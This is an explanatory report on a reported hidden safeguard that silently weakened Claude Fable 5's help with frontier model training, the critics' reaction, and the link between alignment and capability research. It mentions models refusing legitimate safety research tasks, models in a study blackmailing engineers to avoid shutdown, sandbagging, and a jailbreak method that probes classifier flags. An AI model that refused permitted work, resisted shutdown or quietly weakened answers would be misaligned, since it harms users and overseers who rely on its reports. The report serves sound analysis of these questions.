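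With all three methods, the user gets a fluent reply labelled Fable 5. The methods can also weaken answers to different degrees, which a fallback cannot. Anthropic gave no indication of how much worse the answers would be, so they could have been better or worse than Opus 4.8's.

### How much is 0.03% of traffic?

Anthropic estimated that the safeguard would affect about 0.03% of traffic, "concentrated in fewer than 0.1% of organizations". Because so few organisations account for that traffic, the effect on them could be large even though the overall share is small.

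If 10,000 organisations sent a million requests, an average of 100 each, the safeguard would affect 300 requests from fewer than 10 organisations. If those organisations sent the average number, they would send fewer than 1,000 requests in total, and at least 30% of them would get a weakened answer. That minimum would fall to 3% if they sent ten times the average, and to 0.3% if they sent a hundred times the average.

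This calculation assumes that "traffic" means requests and that all the affected requests come from the organisations in question, although "concentrated in" allows for some from elsewhere. If a fifth came from elsewhere, the minimum would be 24% at average traffic and 2.4% at ten times the average.

Companies that build AI models probably use Claude far more than the average customer, so 3% or less is more plausible than 30%. At 3%, a researcher who sends 50 requests a day would get one or two weakened answers on a typical day, often enough to notice if the weakening were detectable. Within an organisation, the team that builds the training software would get most of the weakened answers, and the lawyers would get none.

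The estimate isn't directly comparable with Anthropic's other figure, that under 5% of sessions involved a visible fallback, because a session can contain dozens of requests and counts if even one is flagged.

No outsider could check the 0.03% estimate. As mkotlikov points out, Anthropic defined frontier LLM development, built the detector and produced the number, and it had an interest in the number being small. Customers couldn't count the affected requests because the safeguard left no trace. He also objects that the number measures how often the safeguard acts, not how often it acts by mistake. The figure would have been the same even if half of the affected requests had nothing to do with frontier LLM development.

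This is a good reason not to rely on the estimate, but it isn't evidence that the estimate was wrong. In a review of the system card, *Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5*, thezvi noticed many confident claims on X that the true rate must have been much higher. The people making those claims had no better way to measure the rate than mkotlikov did. Anthropic could at least run its detector on a sample of past traffic, and presumably did something similar.

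### Which research did the safeguard reach?

#### The subjects Anthropic named

Anyone working on Anthropic's three examples (pretraining pipelines, distributed training infrastructure and chip design) should have expected weaker help from Fable 5. A pretraining pipeline collects and cleans a huge amount of text and feeds it to the model. Distributed training infrastructure keeps the copies of the model on different chips synchronized.

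The word "frontier" should narrow these considerably, since very few organisations train models that rival the best, but a project's size is often unclear from a request for help with its code. mkotlikov describes a pretraining pipeline as essentially a program that loads data and a plan for dividing it up, and distributed training as coordinating several chips. A student training a small model on eight chips needs both, and much of the student's code looks like a large laboratory's. A detector might find clues in the surrounding conversation, such as the number of chips or the size of the model, but a user who asks about only one function gives few such clues.

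#### Work near the boundary

Safety pretraining was probably the most exposed to the ban of the subjects Anthropic didn't name. Researchers try to make a model safer from the start by filtering or rewriting the text it learns from. Their goal is alignment, but pursuing it means building a pretraining pipeline. Kirsch's paper on filtering pretraining text involves the same sort of work, whatever its purpose.

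Post-training, the later stage in which developers turn a text predictor into an assistant, was less exposed to the ban. Anthropic didn't mention it among its examples, but those were only examples, and post-training a large model also requires distributed training infrastructure. A group teaching an open-weight model to refuse dangerous requests might have had no trouble with its training examples but received poor help with its training code.

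Interpretability researchers study what happens inside a trained model and often don't train a language model at all, so they had a better claim to be outside the boundary. But they may still need to spread a large model over several chips to examine it. *Thoughts on Claude Fable’s silent safeguards* puts safety pretraining, safety post-training and interpretability all close to the boundary. Its author had asked many friends in safety research whether their work would trigger the safeguard, and almost none could tell.

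Inference code runs a model to produce answers. People use it with finished models, but also in development, because some forms of post-training have the model generate an enormous number of answers and learn from those that score well. Faster inference therefore speeds up this training. Anthropic's help page *Why Claude switched models in your conversation with Fable 5* describes the visible safeguard that replaced the silent one. It includes writing kernels for "certain non-standard chips" among the restricted tasks. A kernel is a small program that carries out a basic calculation on a chip, and both training and inference depend on it. Because the page describes the later safeguard, it doesn't prove that the first version covered kernels, but it suggests that Anthropic's idea of frontier LLM development included some code that people also use for inference.

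Understanding AI reported that critics feared the restrictions would stop academics from benchmarking the model. Outside evaluators could still run benchmarks, but their results might have been wrong. If an independent group had tested how well Fable 5 could help build other AI systems, an ability that safety researchers particularly want to track, its questions would have been the kind that triggered the safeguard. The group would then have unknowingly published the score of a deliberately weakened model. Most outsiders had only Fable 5, but Anthropic could avoid this problem in its own tests. Anthropic explains in the system card that it chose case by case whether to test Mythos 5 without safeguards or Fable 5 with them.

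#### Work Anthropic said was safe

In the original card, Anthropic promised that the safeguard would "not affect the vast majority of coding work". That majority includes websites, business software and, presumably, apps that send requests to a language model someone else has trained. The promise gave AI researchers little reassurance, because they do only a small part of the world's programming and it could have held even if the safeguard had weakened every answer they got.

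In the revised card, Anthropic wrote that its classifiers "should not impact the vast majority of AI development or research". Researchers had wanted this assurance, but Anthropic gave it only after the protest, and about the visible replacement. Anthropic concedes in *Refusals and fallback*, its guide for developers, that harmless machine-learning work can trigger even the replacement restriction.

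### What did users report?

There seems to be no confirmed example of an answer that the silent safeguard weakened. Such examples would probably be missing whether the safeguard worked as Anthropic described or rarely acted, so their absence is weak evidence for either. The existing reports are mostly jokes, guesses and accounts of the visible safeguards.

The most quoted complaint came from Behnam Neyshabur, who used to co-lead Anthropic's effort to develop an AI scientist. According to Goldman, he wrote on X, "Working on AI for cancer? Sorry, I can't help you", and imagined the model becoming "a bit dumb" about the AI part of research on Alzheimer's disease. He was being sarcastic about where the policy would lead, and didn't claim to have tested the model. The safeguard shouldn't have applied to a model that finds tumours in scans, since that isn't a large language model. But training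 one on many chips requires code much like the code Anthropic was restricting, and a detector could have confused the two. Cancer researchers were more likely to trigger the biology classifier, which, unlike this safeguard, notified users when it intervened.

A commenter on the LessWrong post reported asking Fable 5 to check, and try to fix, some possibly incorrect mathematics in a published machine-learning preprint, after which the conversation dropped to Opus 4.8. This looks like a false positive, since checking a proof is very different from building a training cluster. It is one person's unconfirmed report, though, and it must concern a visible safeguard because the user saw the downgrade. The commenter added that the work was good and that they wouldn't have noticed the switch without the notification. Users could easily have missed the silent safeguard in the same way.

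Some people changed their behaviour without any sign that the safeguard had affected them. The LessWrong poster and many of the friends they consulted were "extremely hesitant" to use Fable 5 for their research, and the post cites Nick Cammarata, an interpretability researcher, as another example. They lost some of the model's benefit even if it would have answered all their questions properly.

They had some reason to expect mistakes, since Anthropic had already conceded that its visible classifiers would catch harmless requests. Goldman reported that Andrej Karpathy, a well-known AI researcher who had joined Anthropic the month before, praised the model but called its safeguards "a little too trigger-happy for launch". He presumably meant the visible ones. Anthropic said its silent safeguard could be more precise because it was hidden.

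### Why did Anthropic hide it?

In the ClaudeDevs notice that Willison reproduced, Anthropic explained that users can probe a visible safeguard, so it has to be robust, and making it robust takes time. Anthropic said it could aim an invisible safeguard more narrowly and release the model quickly "with very few false positives".

If a safeguard notifies users when it triggers, someone who wants help with a forbidden training system can change a few words and try again. A program can do this thousands of times, keeping the wordings that come closest to getting through and building new ones from them. According to *Thoughts on Claude Fable’s silent safeguards*, the UK's AI Security Institute had recently published such a method, called boundary-point jailbreaking, which defeated Anthropic's earlier classifiers using only whether they had flagged each prompt. A developer can respond by widening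 the classifier to catch near misses, but it then also catches more innocent users.

If the model just answers somewhat less well, the attacker no longer gets a clear yes or no about whether a wording has worked. The attacker has to judge whether the answer is as good as it could be, which is slow and unreliable. The developer can then keep the boundary narrow. thezvi thought this was Anthropic's actual reasoning and granted that, judged only by the answers users would get, this approach was the friendliest option that met Anthropic's requirements.

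One weakness in the argument is that if secrecy makes a safeguard harder to beat, Anthropic could also have used it against cyberattacks and biological weapons, where a successful jailbreak would do more harm. The LessWrong poster was puzzled that it hadn't. A possible explanation is that a rival gains little from mediocre advice about training, while even a mediocre answer about a pathogen might contain something dangerous, so it is safer to take the strongest model out of the conversation.

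Secrecy also probably would not have fooled the people Anthropic most wanted to stop. According to thezvi, Anthropic later said that its main targets were foreign adversaries, against whom its contract and account bans were almost useless. A commenter on the LessWrong post predicted that Chinese developers would study the pattern for a few hours and then treat a weakened answer like a refusal. Another replied that this would be hard for anyone who had never seen Fable 5's full ability in the subject. Both arguments are reasonable, but large laboratories could detect the weakening more easily than small ones. They can run the training code they receive, time it, and compare it with code from Opus 4.8 or their own engineers. If Fable 5 was clearly better than Opus 4.8 at everything except distributed training, they would soon suspect that it had been weakened there. A doctoral student is unlikely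 to have the time or the chips for such a comparison.

On the day of release, Interconnects asked why Anthropic didn't use a classifier to downgrade AI research requests, as it did for other subjects. Anthropic seems not to have had a classifier ready that was both narrow and hard to evade. When it later switched to a visible safeguard, its spokesperson warned that users might see more false positives.

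### Mistakes that users couldn't report

The main objection to the secrecy is that it also hid the safeguard's mistakes. When a visible classifier flags a harmless request, the user can complain, reword the request or go to another model. *Thoughts on Claude Fable's silent safeguards* says that such complaints had helped Anthropic make its earlier safeguards more precise. With the silent safeguard, users couldn't report false positives because they didn't know about them, so Anthropic lost both the information and some of the pressure to improve. The post also raises the concern that Anthropic could quietly widen the restriction. Outsiders might notice that the model had got worse at something, but they wouldn't know whether this was deliberate.

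A bad answer may come from a hard problem, a poor prompt, or the kind of mistake models often make. mkotlikov argues that users would blame themselves or their data long before they suspected the safeguard. Once Anthropic had disclosed it, people could also wrongly blame the safeguard for ordinary failures.

thezvi considered this suspicion the decisive harm. He argued that weakening 0.03% of requests does little harm, but that the harm is much greater if people worry about 3% of their requests and a tenth or even half of all organisations share the worry. He would have preferred a visible downgrade in ten times as many cases (0.3%), because the worst outcome would be an answer from Opus 4.8, which he considers a good model. His percentages are illustrative, but the safety researchers' hesitation shows that the suspicion affected at least some people.

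He also made the best point on Anthropic's side, that every AI company suppresses some kinds of output without telling users when it does so. Developers train their models to avoid sexual and violent material, for example, and this training may weaken the models in ways nobody has identified. Anthropic's safeguard differed in that it picked out particular requests and made the model answer them worse than it could, while users believed they were getting the best answer it could give.

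When a model deliberately weakens its answers by itself, AI safety researchers call it sandbagging. They study it because a model pursuing its own goals might pretend to help while holding back. In the same system card, Anthropic considers the risk of a misaligned model "undermining R&D within other high-resource AI developers". thezvi noted the tension between guarding against this and building a safeguard that held back the same kind of research on purpose. The two cases differ because Anthropic chose and published its restriction, whereas it would do neither with a scheming model's sandbagging. But a user who got a weakened answer couldn't have told whether the restriction or sandbagging had caused it.

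### What did Anthropic report about the model's welfare?

Anthropic takes seriously the possibility that its models have interests, though it doesn't claim to know that they do. In Section 7.6 of the system card (page 250), it describes two concerns that arose while it was developing the silent safeguard. It tested for them on Mythos 5, which has the same weights as Fable 5.

The first concern was apparent distress. Early prototypes of the safeguard made Mythos 5's reasoning fail repeatedly, and the model then produced text that looked distressed. Anthropic compared this to "answer thrashing", which it had documented in the system card for Claude Mythos Preview. In answer thrashing, a model works out one answer but writes another, notices the error and makes it again. Anthropic then monitored the model's outward behaviour and its internal states, using probes, which are small classifiers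 that check those states for signs of distress. It reported that the launched version of the safeguard caused no more apparent distress than running the model without one.

The prototypes' repeated breakdowns in reasoning also hint at the mechanism. A steering vector or a badly trained addition might cause them, but an instruction to give less detailed advice ordinarily wouldn't. Anthropic calls the safeguard a "runtime modification of Claude's capabilities", which fits this, but it doesn't say which method the prototypes used or whether the launched version used the same one.

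The other concern was that the safeguard might go against Mythos 5's preferences. Anthropic gave Claude models internal documents about the plan and interviewed them, partly by hand and partly with automated questions. Mythos 5 raised various concerns. Anthropic writes that it had resolved the central ones by launch, but doesn't explain what they were or how it resolved them. Mythos 5 preferred the visible fallback that came later, but still had some concerns about it.

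In *Fable and Mythos Model Welfare*, thezvi didn't believe the finding that the safeguard caused no added distress. He thought it would obviously distress Claude, and that Anthropic would have found this if it were better at noticing such things. He pointed out that Mythos 5 had raised the welfare implications of runtime modifications in the longer welfare interviews and had asked Anthropic to apply its welfare process to them. He took this as a strong sign that Anthropic should have known better than to try the safeguard.

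His confidence goes further than the evidence, but Anthropic's finding is also hard to assess because Section 7.6 contains no figures. The probes may also be less reliable than they seem. In another of Anthropic's tests, which thezvi discusses, they registered more joy and tranquillity, and less sadness and fear, when the interviewer claimed to be from the model welfare team. He suspects that training has taught the model to appear happy when it detects a welfare assessment. Such a bias wouldn't necessarily invalidate a comparison between the model with and without the safeguard, since it could affect both equally, but it could hide a difference if the model appeared content in both conditions.

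The LessWrong author asked Fable 5 about the policy. Fable 5 searched the web, found several articles about the dispute, and then described silent weakening as "considerably more uncomfortable than refusal", because a refusal at least lets the user know where they stand. But it called a narrow, publicly disclosed version defensible. The author warned that the articles had probably influenced its answer.

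## Can alignment research be separated from capability research?

Alignment research can be only partly separated from capability research. The two have different aims, but they often use the same models, code and training methods. Much alignment research involves no model-building, so a restriction on frontier LLM development should hardly affect it. Other alignment research requires training models, and Anthropic can't reliably refuse to help capability researchers without also refusing some of the people doing this work. Brown's claim that the two are coupled is therefore partly right. However, help with alignment research can also speed up the development of more capable AI, so the coupling doesn't imply that Anthropic should help everyone.

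### The argument in steps

In the recorded thread, Brown doesn't explain how a ban on building models would harm alignment research. A full argument would probably start from the premise that researchers learn to make capable models safe by working with such models and the tools that build them. Researchers outside the large companies can do this only with open-weight models, because Anthropic and its closest rivals keep the weights of their best models private. If Anthropic stops people from building open-weight models with Claude, it also holds back alignment research, whether or not it means to.

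### Does alignment research need capable models?

Many alignment researchers need capable models because some misbehaviour appears only in models able to carry it out. *Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov, Jermyn et al., 2026) describes an earlier Anthropic study that placed models from across the industry in fictional ethical dilemmas, where some blackmailed engineers to avoid being shut down. A model too weak to understand its situation would not have done this, so researchers with only that model could not have studied the behaviour.

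OpenAI's early safety researchers ran into a similar problem. *What just happened?*, an essay on the history of the field by a researcher who joined OpenAI in 2021, quotes Geoffrey Irving on the team's struggle to get language models to follow instructions. The team eventually decided to "just make the language models stronger". Dario Amodei, who then worked at OpenAI and now runs Anthropic, gave a similar reason in 2019, saying he wanted a model strong enough to discuss human values meaningfully with people.

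Anthropic still reasons this way. Its *Risk Report* (2026), published in February, defends the company's position as a frontier developer partly on the grounds that Anthropic can test safety practices at the frontier and make them cheaper. Without that position, the company writes, "we would simply be theorizing" about how to make them work. Anthropic can hardly dismiss the idea of coupling when a customer raises it, since it uses a version of the same idea to justify building frontier models. But its version is narrower than Brown's, because it concerns practices that a company must be able to afford while competing, and Anthropic says that much of its technical safety research aims at scientific understanding instead.

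Some alignment research needs no capable model, such as work in agent foundations, a largely theoretical field that studies how goal-directed systems reason. The essay's author now favours this field. More importantly for this dispute, researchers can work with a capable model without building one, for example by questioning Fable 5.

### Does it need the tools that build them?

The best evidence that it does comes from reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). People compare pairs of answers from a language model and choose the better one. Developers train a second model, the reward model, to predict these choices, then adjust the language model so its answers score highly. Alignment researchers at OpenAI applied this method to language models in a series of papers that led to InstructGPT.

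RLHF made OpenAI's models much more useful. OpenAI's labellers preferred answers from an InstructGPT model with 1.3 billion parameters to those from a GPT-3 model with 175 billion. OpenAI also reported that InstructGPT made up facts less often, so the same training improved both its usefulness and its behaviour. Such work is hard to classify as either alignment or capability research, because a model that ignores instructions is both less useful and less aligned.

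Anthropic staff said in December 2025 that alignment researchers take part in every stage of training. According to Kutasov and colleagues, Claude 4 was the first model family Anthropic assessed for alignment during training. In later experiments, they trained a model to advise people on ethical dilemmas, and its own misbehaviour on one test fell to about zero. Training on cases like those in the test also improved the score, but not the results of separate audits. The researchers had to train and compare several versions of a model to find this difference.

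The staff statement is weaker evidence than the experiments. It describes how Anthropic organises its work, and a company can put alignment researchers on every team even if some alignment projects don't depend on every team.

In May 2026, Anthropic also published research on model specifications, documents that set out how a developer wants its model to behave. The research involved training open-weight Llama and Qwen models. If Anthropic's own researchers find it useful to train open models, outsiders can fairly say the same. But other companies had already pretrained these models, and RLHF also starts from a pretrained model. These examples are stronger evidence that alignment researchers need training tools than that they need to build frontier models from scratch.

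Safety pretraining is therefore the clearest case of alignment research that depends on what Anthropic restricted, because it requires a pretraining pipeline even for a small model.

### How much needs no training at all?

Evaluators can do much of their work on finished models. *Epistemic Norms for AI Safety and Alignment Research* (2026) explains how their task differs from ordinary AI research. Capability researchers try to show that a system can do something, and they usually improve its average performance. Alignment researchers have to show what nobody can make the system do, even deliberately, and limit the worst outcomes. If a model behaves well in 99.9% of cases, they learn more from the remaining 0.1%.

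Alignment and capability research differ in their aims and standards of proof, but not always in their methods. A researcher may need the same training code to remove a failure as to raise average performance. But finding failures often takes only patience and access to the model.

Oversight can also rely on finished models. In the February report, Anthropic describes using Claude Opus 4.5 to look for misaligned actions when its employees use Claude Code. For more than 90% of employees, Opus 4.5 checked at least 10% of code edits and commands. It flagged roughly 10,000 cases a week, and a second model, Claude Sonnet 4.5, removed common false alarms. Building such a system takes engineering, but not the kinds Anthropic named as examples of frontier LLM development.

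Most interpretability projects need no new frontier model either, although some of them share code with restricted work.

### Do outsiders depend on open models?

Researchers who want to examine or change a model's weights need open models unless a company gives them access, and they can't do either with Claude through an API. Researchers who study behaviour have more choice, and many choose Claude. Anthropic estimates that, at any given time, outside work equivalent to that of dozens of full-time researchers goes into looking for serious misalignment in its released models. As rough indicators, it says that other researchers cited its paper on Constitutional AI, an alignment method, more than 1,000 times in 2025, and that over 900 LessWrong posts in a year mentioned Claude. Anthropic concedes that both numbers overstate the amount of relevant work.

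Open models are therefore essential for part of alignment research, but Anthropic's ban does not prohibit that research. It only forbids people from using Claude to build competing models. They may still write the code themselves or use other tools, and existing open-weight models remain available.

The ban does more damage if open models fall far behind closed ones. Findings about an old, weak model may not hold for a new, strong one, so researchers need open models that keep up. Building such a model is capability research by any ordinary definition, even if alignment researchers benefit the most. The need for such models is the strongest part of Brown's position, but it also concerns Anthropic most directly, because anyone can use a better open model, including people with no interest in safety.

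### Could a classifier tell the two apart?

A classifier can easily distinguish a request to design a training chip from a request to write test questions about honesty, but it has much more trouble telling requests apart when researchers with different aims need the same code.

A user who asks why training fails when they spread a model over 64 chips may be testing whether removing text about pathogens from the training data makes a model safer, or they may be building a rival to Claude. If both kinds of user send the same words, a classifier that receives only those words can't distinguish them, however well Anthropic has trained it. More context would help, but users can lie about their purpose. If Anthropic exempted everyone who mentioned safety, its rivals would soon claim to be doing safety research.

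Some information about a dangerous pathogen is risky no matter who receives it, but the risk from ordinary training code depends largely on the developer's resources and safeguards, which may not be clear from a single request.

Anthropic tested whether its models would refuse to help with safety research. According to the system card, it gave them single requests for coding help with a clear AI safety application. Fable 5 refused slightly more often than Mythos 5, but both refused less often than any model Anthropic had tested before.

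The result is encouraging for everyday safety work, but it is weak evidence about requests on the border between alignment and capability research. The test used requests with a clear purpose, and the difficult ones have a stated purpose that is unclear or could be false. The test also counted refusals, so it would have missed answers that were quietly weakened. The result probably dates from the time of the silent safeguard, because the changelog records no change to this part of the card.

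Claude has also misjudged safety research with no classifier involved. The UK's AI Security Institute found that Claude Opus 4.5 sometimes refused safety research tasks for dubious reasons, although Anthropic considered such refusals rare and easy to get around. In *Anthropic Risk Report*, thezvi (2026) recounts a stranger case from Anthropic's next risk report. Anthropic asked Claude to look for new kinds of training data that would make a model misaligned, as part of a controlled experiment. Claude was willing to improve existing methods but not to invent new ones. Anthropic discovered this three days later, when someone reviewed the notebook by hand.

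thezvi was sympathetic to Claude, since a new way to make models misaligned is useful to attackers as well as researchers. Claude was guarding against misuse here, not against competition, so the case is only a partial parallel. But it shows that a legitimate purpose can be hard to recognise even inside Anthropic, over a long task with plenty of context.

Classifiers can become more precise after launch. In August, Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026) announced an update that reduced biology-related fallbacks by about 85% in the company's testing. At launch two months earlier, Anthropic had prioritized robustness and coverage over precision in order to release Fable 5 sooner. A similar update could spare many machine-learning researchers whose work only resembles frontier LLM development, but it could not distinguish between identical requests made for different purposes.

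For those, Anthropic would have to consider who was asking. *Misalignment or misuse?* (2025) suggests that developers could prevent misuse with more specific information about who uses which AI systems, and how. Anthropic was already planning a similar programme for biology, in which vetted users could apply for access to Mythos 5. A programme for alignment researchers could work the same way, and the commercial terms already allow Anthropic to approve exceptions. It would probably favour established groups over students, and it would let Anthropic decide whose research qualified. That power bears on the charge of monopoly that critics made in June.

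### Anthropic's case for withholding help

Anthropic worried that even if Claude itself caused no harm, the company's work might lead a less careful developer to build something similar sooner. Both versions of the system card cite Section 6.1 of Anthropic's February risk report for this concern.

In Section 6.1, Anthropic lists three ways this could happen: rivals might distil its models, they might learn its methods through leaks or by studying the models, or Anthropic's success might attract investment and increase the supply of computing power across the industry. None of these involves a rival asking Claude to write its training code, which is what the safeguard for frontier LLM development was supposed to hinder. Section 6.1 therefore supports Anthropic's general worry about acceleration but not this particular restriction.

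The original system card partly filled the gap. In the passage Willison quoted, Anthropic justified the safeguard by citing "the ability of recent models to accelerate their own development". The February report had focused on Claude Opus 4.6, a weaker model than Fable 5, so Anthropic may have thought the direct route mattered less then. According to thezvi, Anthropic had added the route to its list by August.

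Anthropic was also unsure that acceleration was harmful overall. In a footnote to Section 6.1, it gives reasons on both sides:

- Faster progress leaves less time to study models that are "capable enough to be informative objects of study" but not yet very dangerous. Developers also have less time to improve their safeguards, and governments and the public have less time to adapt.
- Faster progress may preserve the lead that democracies have over authoritarian states. It may also mean that very advanced AI arrives while developers still use today's training methods, which Anthropic considers less likely than some alternatives to produce dangerous goals. And if such AI arrives while chips are relatively scarce, what follows may be less abrupt.

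The argument about democracies depends on which developers speed up. It would support helping an open-model developer in a democracy and refusing one in an authoritarian state, but a subject-based classifier treats them the same. Open weights complicate this further, since developers in both kinds of state can download them.

In a later report that the Council on Foreign Relations quoted, Anthropic took a firmer position, writing that an effective slowdown would "likely be a good thing" if it were possible. That condition matters because Anthropic's refusal slows a rival very little if the rival can get nearly the same help from another company's model.

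Evidence of how much Claude speeds up AI development is also limited. Anthropic found that Mythos 5 wasn't close to replacing its research staff, and that AI had not caused a sustained doubling in the pace of its own progress. A smaller increase of 30% or 50% could still matter to a competitor. In its system card for the later Fable 5.1, Anthropic judged the model's effect on its internal research to be in line with current trends. But in August the company saw signs that its models were getting faster at automated research, Axios reported in *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* (2026).

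All these assessments concern research by Anthropic's staff on its own chips. A smaller developer might gain more from Claude because it has fewer experts, or less because it lacks the chips to test Claude's suggestions. Outside reviewers haven't settled this either. METR (2026), an organisation that evaluates the risks of advanced AI, reviewed the February report's chapter on automated research, which is separate from Section 6.1.

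### Can alignment research speed up AI?

If alignment and capability research are linked, a ban on helping with capability research does more harm to safety, and Brown's argument relies on this. But help intended for alignment researchers is also more likely to speed up capabilities, and Anthropic can appeal to that.

People in the field worried about this long before Fable 5. *What just happened?* argues that alignment researchers did so much to advance AI over the past decade that the distinction between the two kinds of research "lost most of its meaning". The main examples include RLHF and WebGPT, an OpenAI model that could browse the web. Some researchers who cared about alignment joined the WebGPT project, and one reason offered for the project was that a model able to look things up would be more honest. ChatGPT then inherited much of WebGPT's code and techniques from InstructGPT,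 and one member of the team called it "WebGPT minus the Web". ChatGPT's launch brought many billions of dollars into AI.

Paul Christiano, who worked on RLHF at OpenAI, has argued that RLHF wasn't very important to this success, and that ChatGPT would have had a similar effect if OpenAI had simply trained it on examples of good conversations. The essay cites the InstructGPT result in response. The larger model had already been trained on good examples and still lost to a much smaller one trained with RLHF. This makes Christiano's claim harder to accept but doesn't refute it, because the preferences of OpenAI's labellers don't show how many people would have used a ChatGPT without RLHF.

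Christiano also argued that holding RLHF back would only have delayed progress, which would then have come more suddenly. The author considers such arguments too convenient, since people used them to defend speeding up whichever part of AI development they wanted to work on. Still, the author isn't confident that the acceleration was bad for the world. RLHF shows that alignment research can have a large effect on capabilities, but it is an unusually successful example, and most alignment papers have probably had no comparable effect.

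Alignment research could also speed up AI by solving problems that hold capabilities back. *From AGI to ASI* (2026) notes that developers can't make good use of unsafe or uncontrollable systems, in automated research or elsewhere, so alignment problems may slow the growth of capabilities. The paper makes this point briefly, doesn't measure the effect, and otherwise assumes sufficient progress on alignment. Still, the point would apply even to researchers who never train a frontier model.

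*Against racing to AGI* (2025) helps show why the pace of AI progress matters for safety research. If AI progresses twice as fast, researchers have half as long to use each generation of models for safety work before a stronger one replaces it. Tests designed for one range of abilities also go out of date sooner.

The same reasoning can include the benefits of access. Suppose open access to Claude multiplies the speed of alignment research by *a* and the speed of capability progress by *c*. Each level of capability then lasts 1/*c* as long, so researchers complete *a*/*c* times as much alignment work at that level. If access makes alignment research 30% faster and capability progress 10% faster, they complete about 18% more alignment work at each level. If those figures are reversed, they complete about 15% less. If the two are so tightly coupled that *a* and *c* are equal, the amount stays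 the same.

Perfect coupling would therefore undermine Brown's objection on this measure. His case is stronger if access helps alignment researchers more than it helps the companies at the frontier. This could well be true when the access goes to open-model developers far behind the frontier, because speeding them up would barely change the pace there. But the ratio leaves out two of Anthropic's concerns. A developer who is behind may still reach a dangerous level of capability sooner without adequate safeguards, and society has less time to adapt whenever *c* rises, even if *a* rises more.

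### What would settle the matter?

Nobody seems to have measured *a* or *c* for Fable 5. Anthropic could estimate both by recruiting alignment groups and capability groups and giving some of each unrestricted access and the rest the restricted version. Outside reviewers who didn't know which group had which version would then judge how much useful research each group finished, since refusal rates and hours saved on coding could miss the effect. The restricted groups would notice the fallbacks, which might affect their effort, and a few months might be too short to judge research. Even so, a rough estimate would be better than the guesses both sides now rely on.

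General scores for research ability can't replace such an experiment. According to thezvi, Mythos Preview scored 54.8% and Mythos 5 scored 50.3% on Anthropic's test of whether a model can substitute for the company's researchers, although Anthropic considers Mythos 5 the more capable model overall. Neither score shows which kind of research benefits more.

Anthropic could also examine a sample of flagged requests, with the users' permission, and publish how many came from alignment projects. Users who thought the classifier was wrong could submit their work for review. This would show how often the safeguard flagged alignment researchers, but not how much the weaker help hindered their work.

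Researchers could supply some of the evidence themselves. *Misalignment or misuse?* treats whether alignment work increases the risk of misuse as an empirical question whose answer may vary by technique. It proposes that technical alignment papers include a short assessment of whether the technique would help malicious or irresponsible people. The assessment could also cover whether the technique makes models more capable or cheaper to train.

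If the experiment showed that alignment groups lost little by using Opus 4.8 for the restricted tasks, the link between alignment and capability research would matter much less in practice. If alignment groups lost more than capability groups did, Anthropic would have good reason to narrow the classifier or exempt alignment groups, even if it still wanted to slow its rivals.

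## How did academic and open-source researchers respond?

Most researchers who commented publicly objected to the silent safeguard. Some would have accepted a restriction that users could see, but others thought Anthropic shouldn't restrict AI research at all. Few of them relied on Brown's claim that alignment and capability research are coupled.

### Could researchers trust the answers?

Nathan Lambert, the open-model researcher who writes Interconnects, objected on the day of release. On X, according to Goldman, he called the loss of access "appalling" and described Anthropic as "anti-science, and therefore anti-progress and anti-safety". In his Interconnects essay, he found the visible filters on cybersecurity and biology frustrating but consistent, and thought Anthropic was within its rights to impose them. He couldn't accept that Anthropic treated AI research differently and hid this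 from users. He called a model that gets less intelligent without notifying him "categorically misaligned AI".

Whether that is misalignment depends on whose intentions count, since Fable 5 would have been doing what Anthropic wanted and not what the user wanted. *Thoughts on Claude Fable’s silent safeguards* suggested that if AI companies can already control their models fairly well, the central question may be whether the company is aligned with humanity, not whether the model is aligned with its user. It called sandbagging competitors "a far cry from scheming against the species" and didn't accuse Anthropic of being misaligned with humanity.

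After Anthropic reversed its policy, Lambert, writing as natolambert, explained in *Anthropic walks back silently nerfing AI researchers* that the silence had damaged his trust in Anthropic more than a restriction on access would have. He had expected Anthropic to restrict AI research eventually, and he could accept extra false positives at launch. With a visible fallback, he could try Fable 5 in his own work and see where it was restricted. He still thought the damage to users' trust was permanent, though his willingness to test the model again suggests that he had not lost all of his own.

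Elie Bakouch, who trains models at Prime Intellect, made a similar complaint. According to MIT Sloan Management Review Middle East's *Anthropic Reverses Claude Restrictions After Research Community's Pushback*, he wrote that lying to the user in this way "sets a very bad precedent and is extremely unaligned".

In a statement reported in robotwave's *AI Waves 13*, the research platform alphaXiv argued that a researcher who gets a silently weakened answer can't tell whether an experiment failed because of the idea, the implementation or the provider. For example, a student might ask Fable 5 to program a new training method, see no improvement, and abandon a method that works.

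Researchers already face this problem with ordinary mistakes, and careful researchers check new code against a known result. Repeating the work also tends to expose ordinary mistakes, because they vary from one attempt to the next. But a safeguard that weakens every answer on a subject could produce the same disappointing result each time, and the student would take the repetition as confirmation.

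### Who gets to do AI research?

Will Brown, Prime Intellect's research lead, complained to Wired that he felt Anthropic was telling the public that it trusted nobody else to do AI research, and that "We are the only ones who have to do AI research." His complaint would have applied to a visible restriction too. The Next Web's *Anthropic’s Claude Fable 5 curbs target China* (2026) attributes the remark to him, and The Decoder's *Anthropic admits wrong tradeoff after invisibly throttling rival AI researchers* has a longer version.

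Behnam Neyshabur, the former Anthropic researcher who joked about cancer and Alzheimer's disease, made a more general argument in another post, which Goldman quoted. He said he had been predicting this direction for eight months, and that he believed concentrating such capabilities slows scientific progress and is "net negative for humanity".

Lambert offered a reason why it might. He argued that science advances when a community tests and gradually accepts ideas, which requires many independent people who can evaluate them. If only a few companies have the best models and the computing power to use them, outsiders can't check the companies' results or pursue ideas the companies overlooked. His argument applies better to published science than to commercial engineering, where a company can improve its product without persuading anyone else that its methods are right.

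*Thoughts on Claude Fable’s silent safeguards* warns of two dangers. The first is the precedent set when a small group at Anthropic decided overnight to put AI research in the same category as bioterrorism and cyberattacks. The second is that if Fable 5 speeds up AI development, withholding that help from everyone else makes it harder for universities, open-source developers and other companies to catch up.

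The restriction gave Anthropic an advantage over researchers but not control of the field, because they could still use Opus 4.8, other companies' models, or their own skills. The size of that advantage depends on how much better Fable 5 was than those alternatives. Making the fallback visible did not reduce the advantage, which would grow if Anthropic's lead did.

### Jeremy Howard's proposal

Jeremy Howard, co-founder of the non-profit research group fast.ai, argued that Anthropic had its policy backwards. If it wanted to slow down AI systems that help build better AI systems, he wrote, it should stop using its own top model for frontier research and let everyone else use it. He argued that the frontier would then, by definition, not advance, and that this would also avoid a dangerous imbalance of power.

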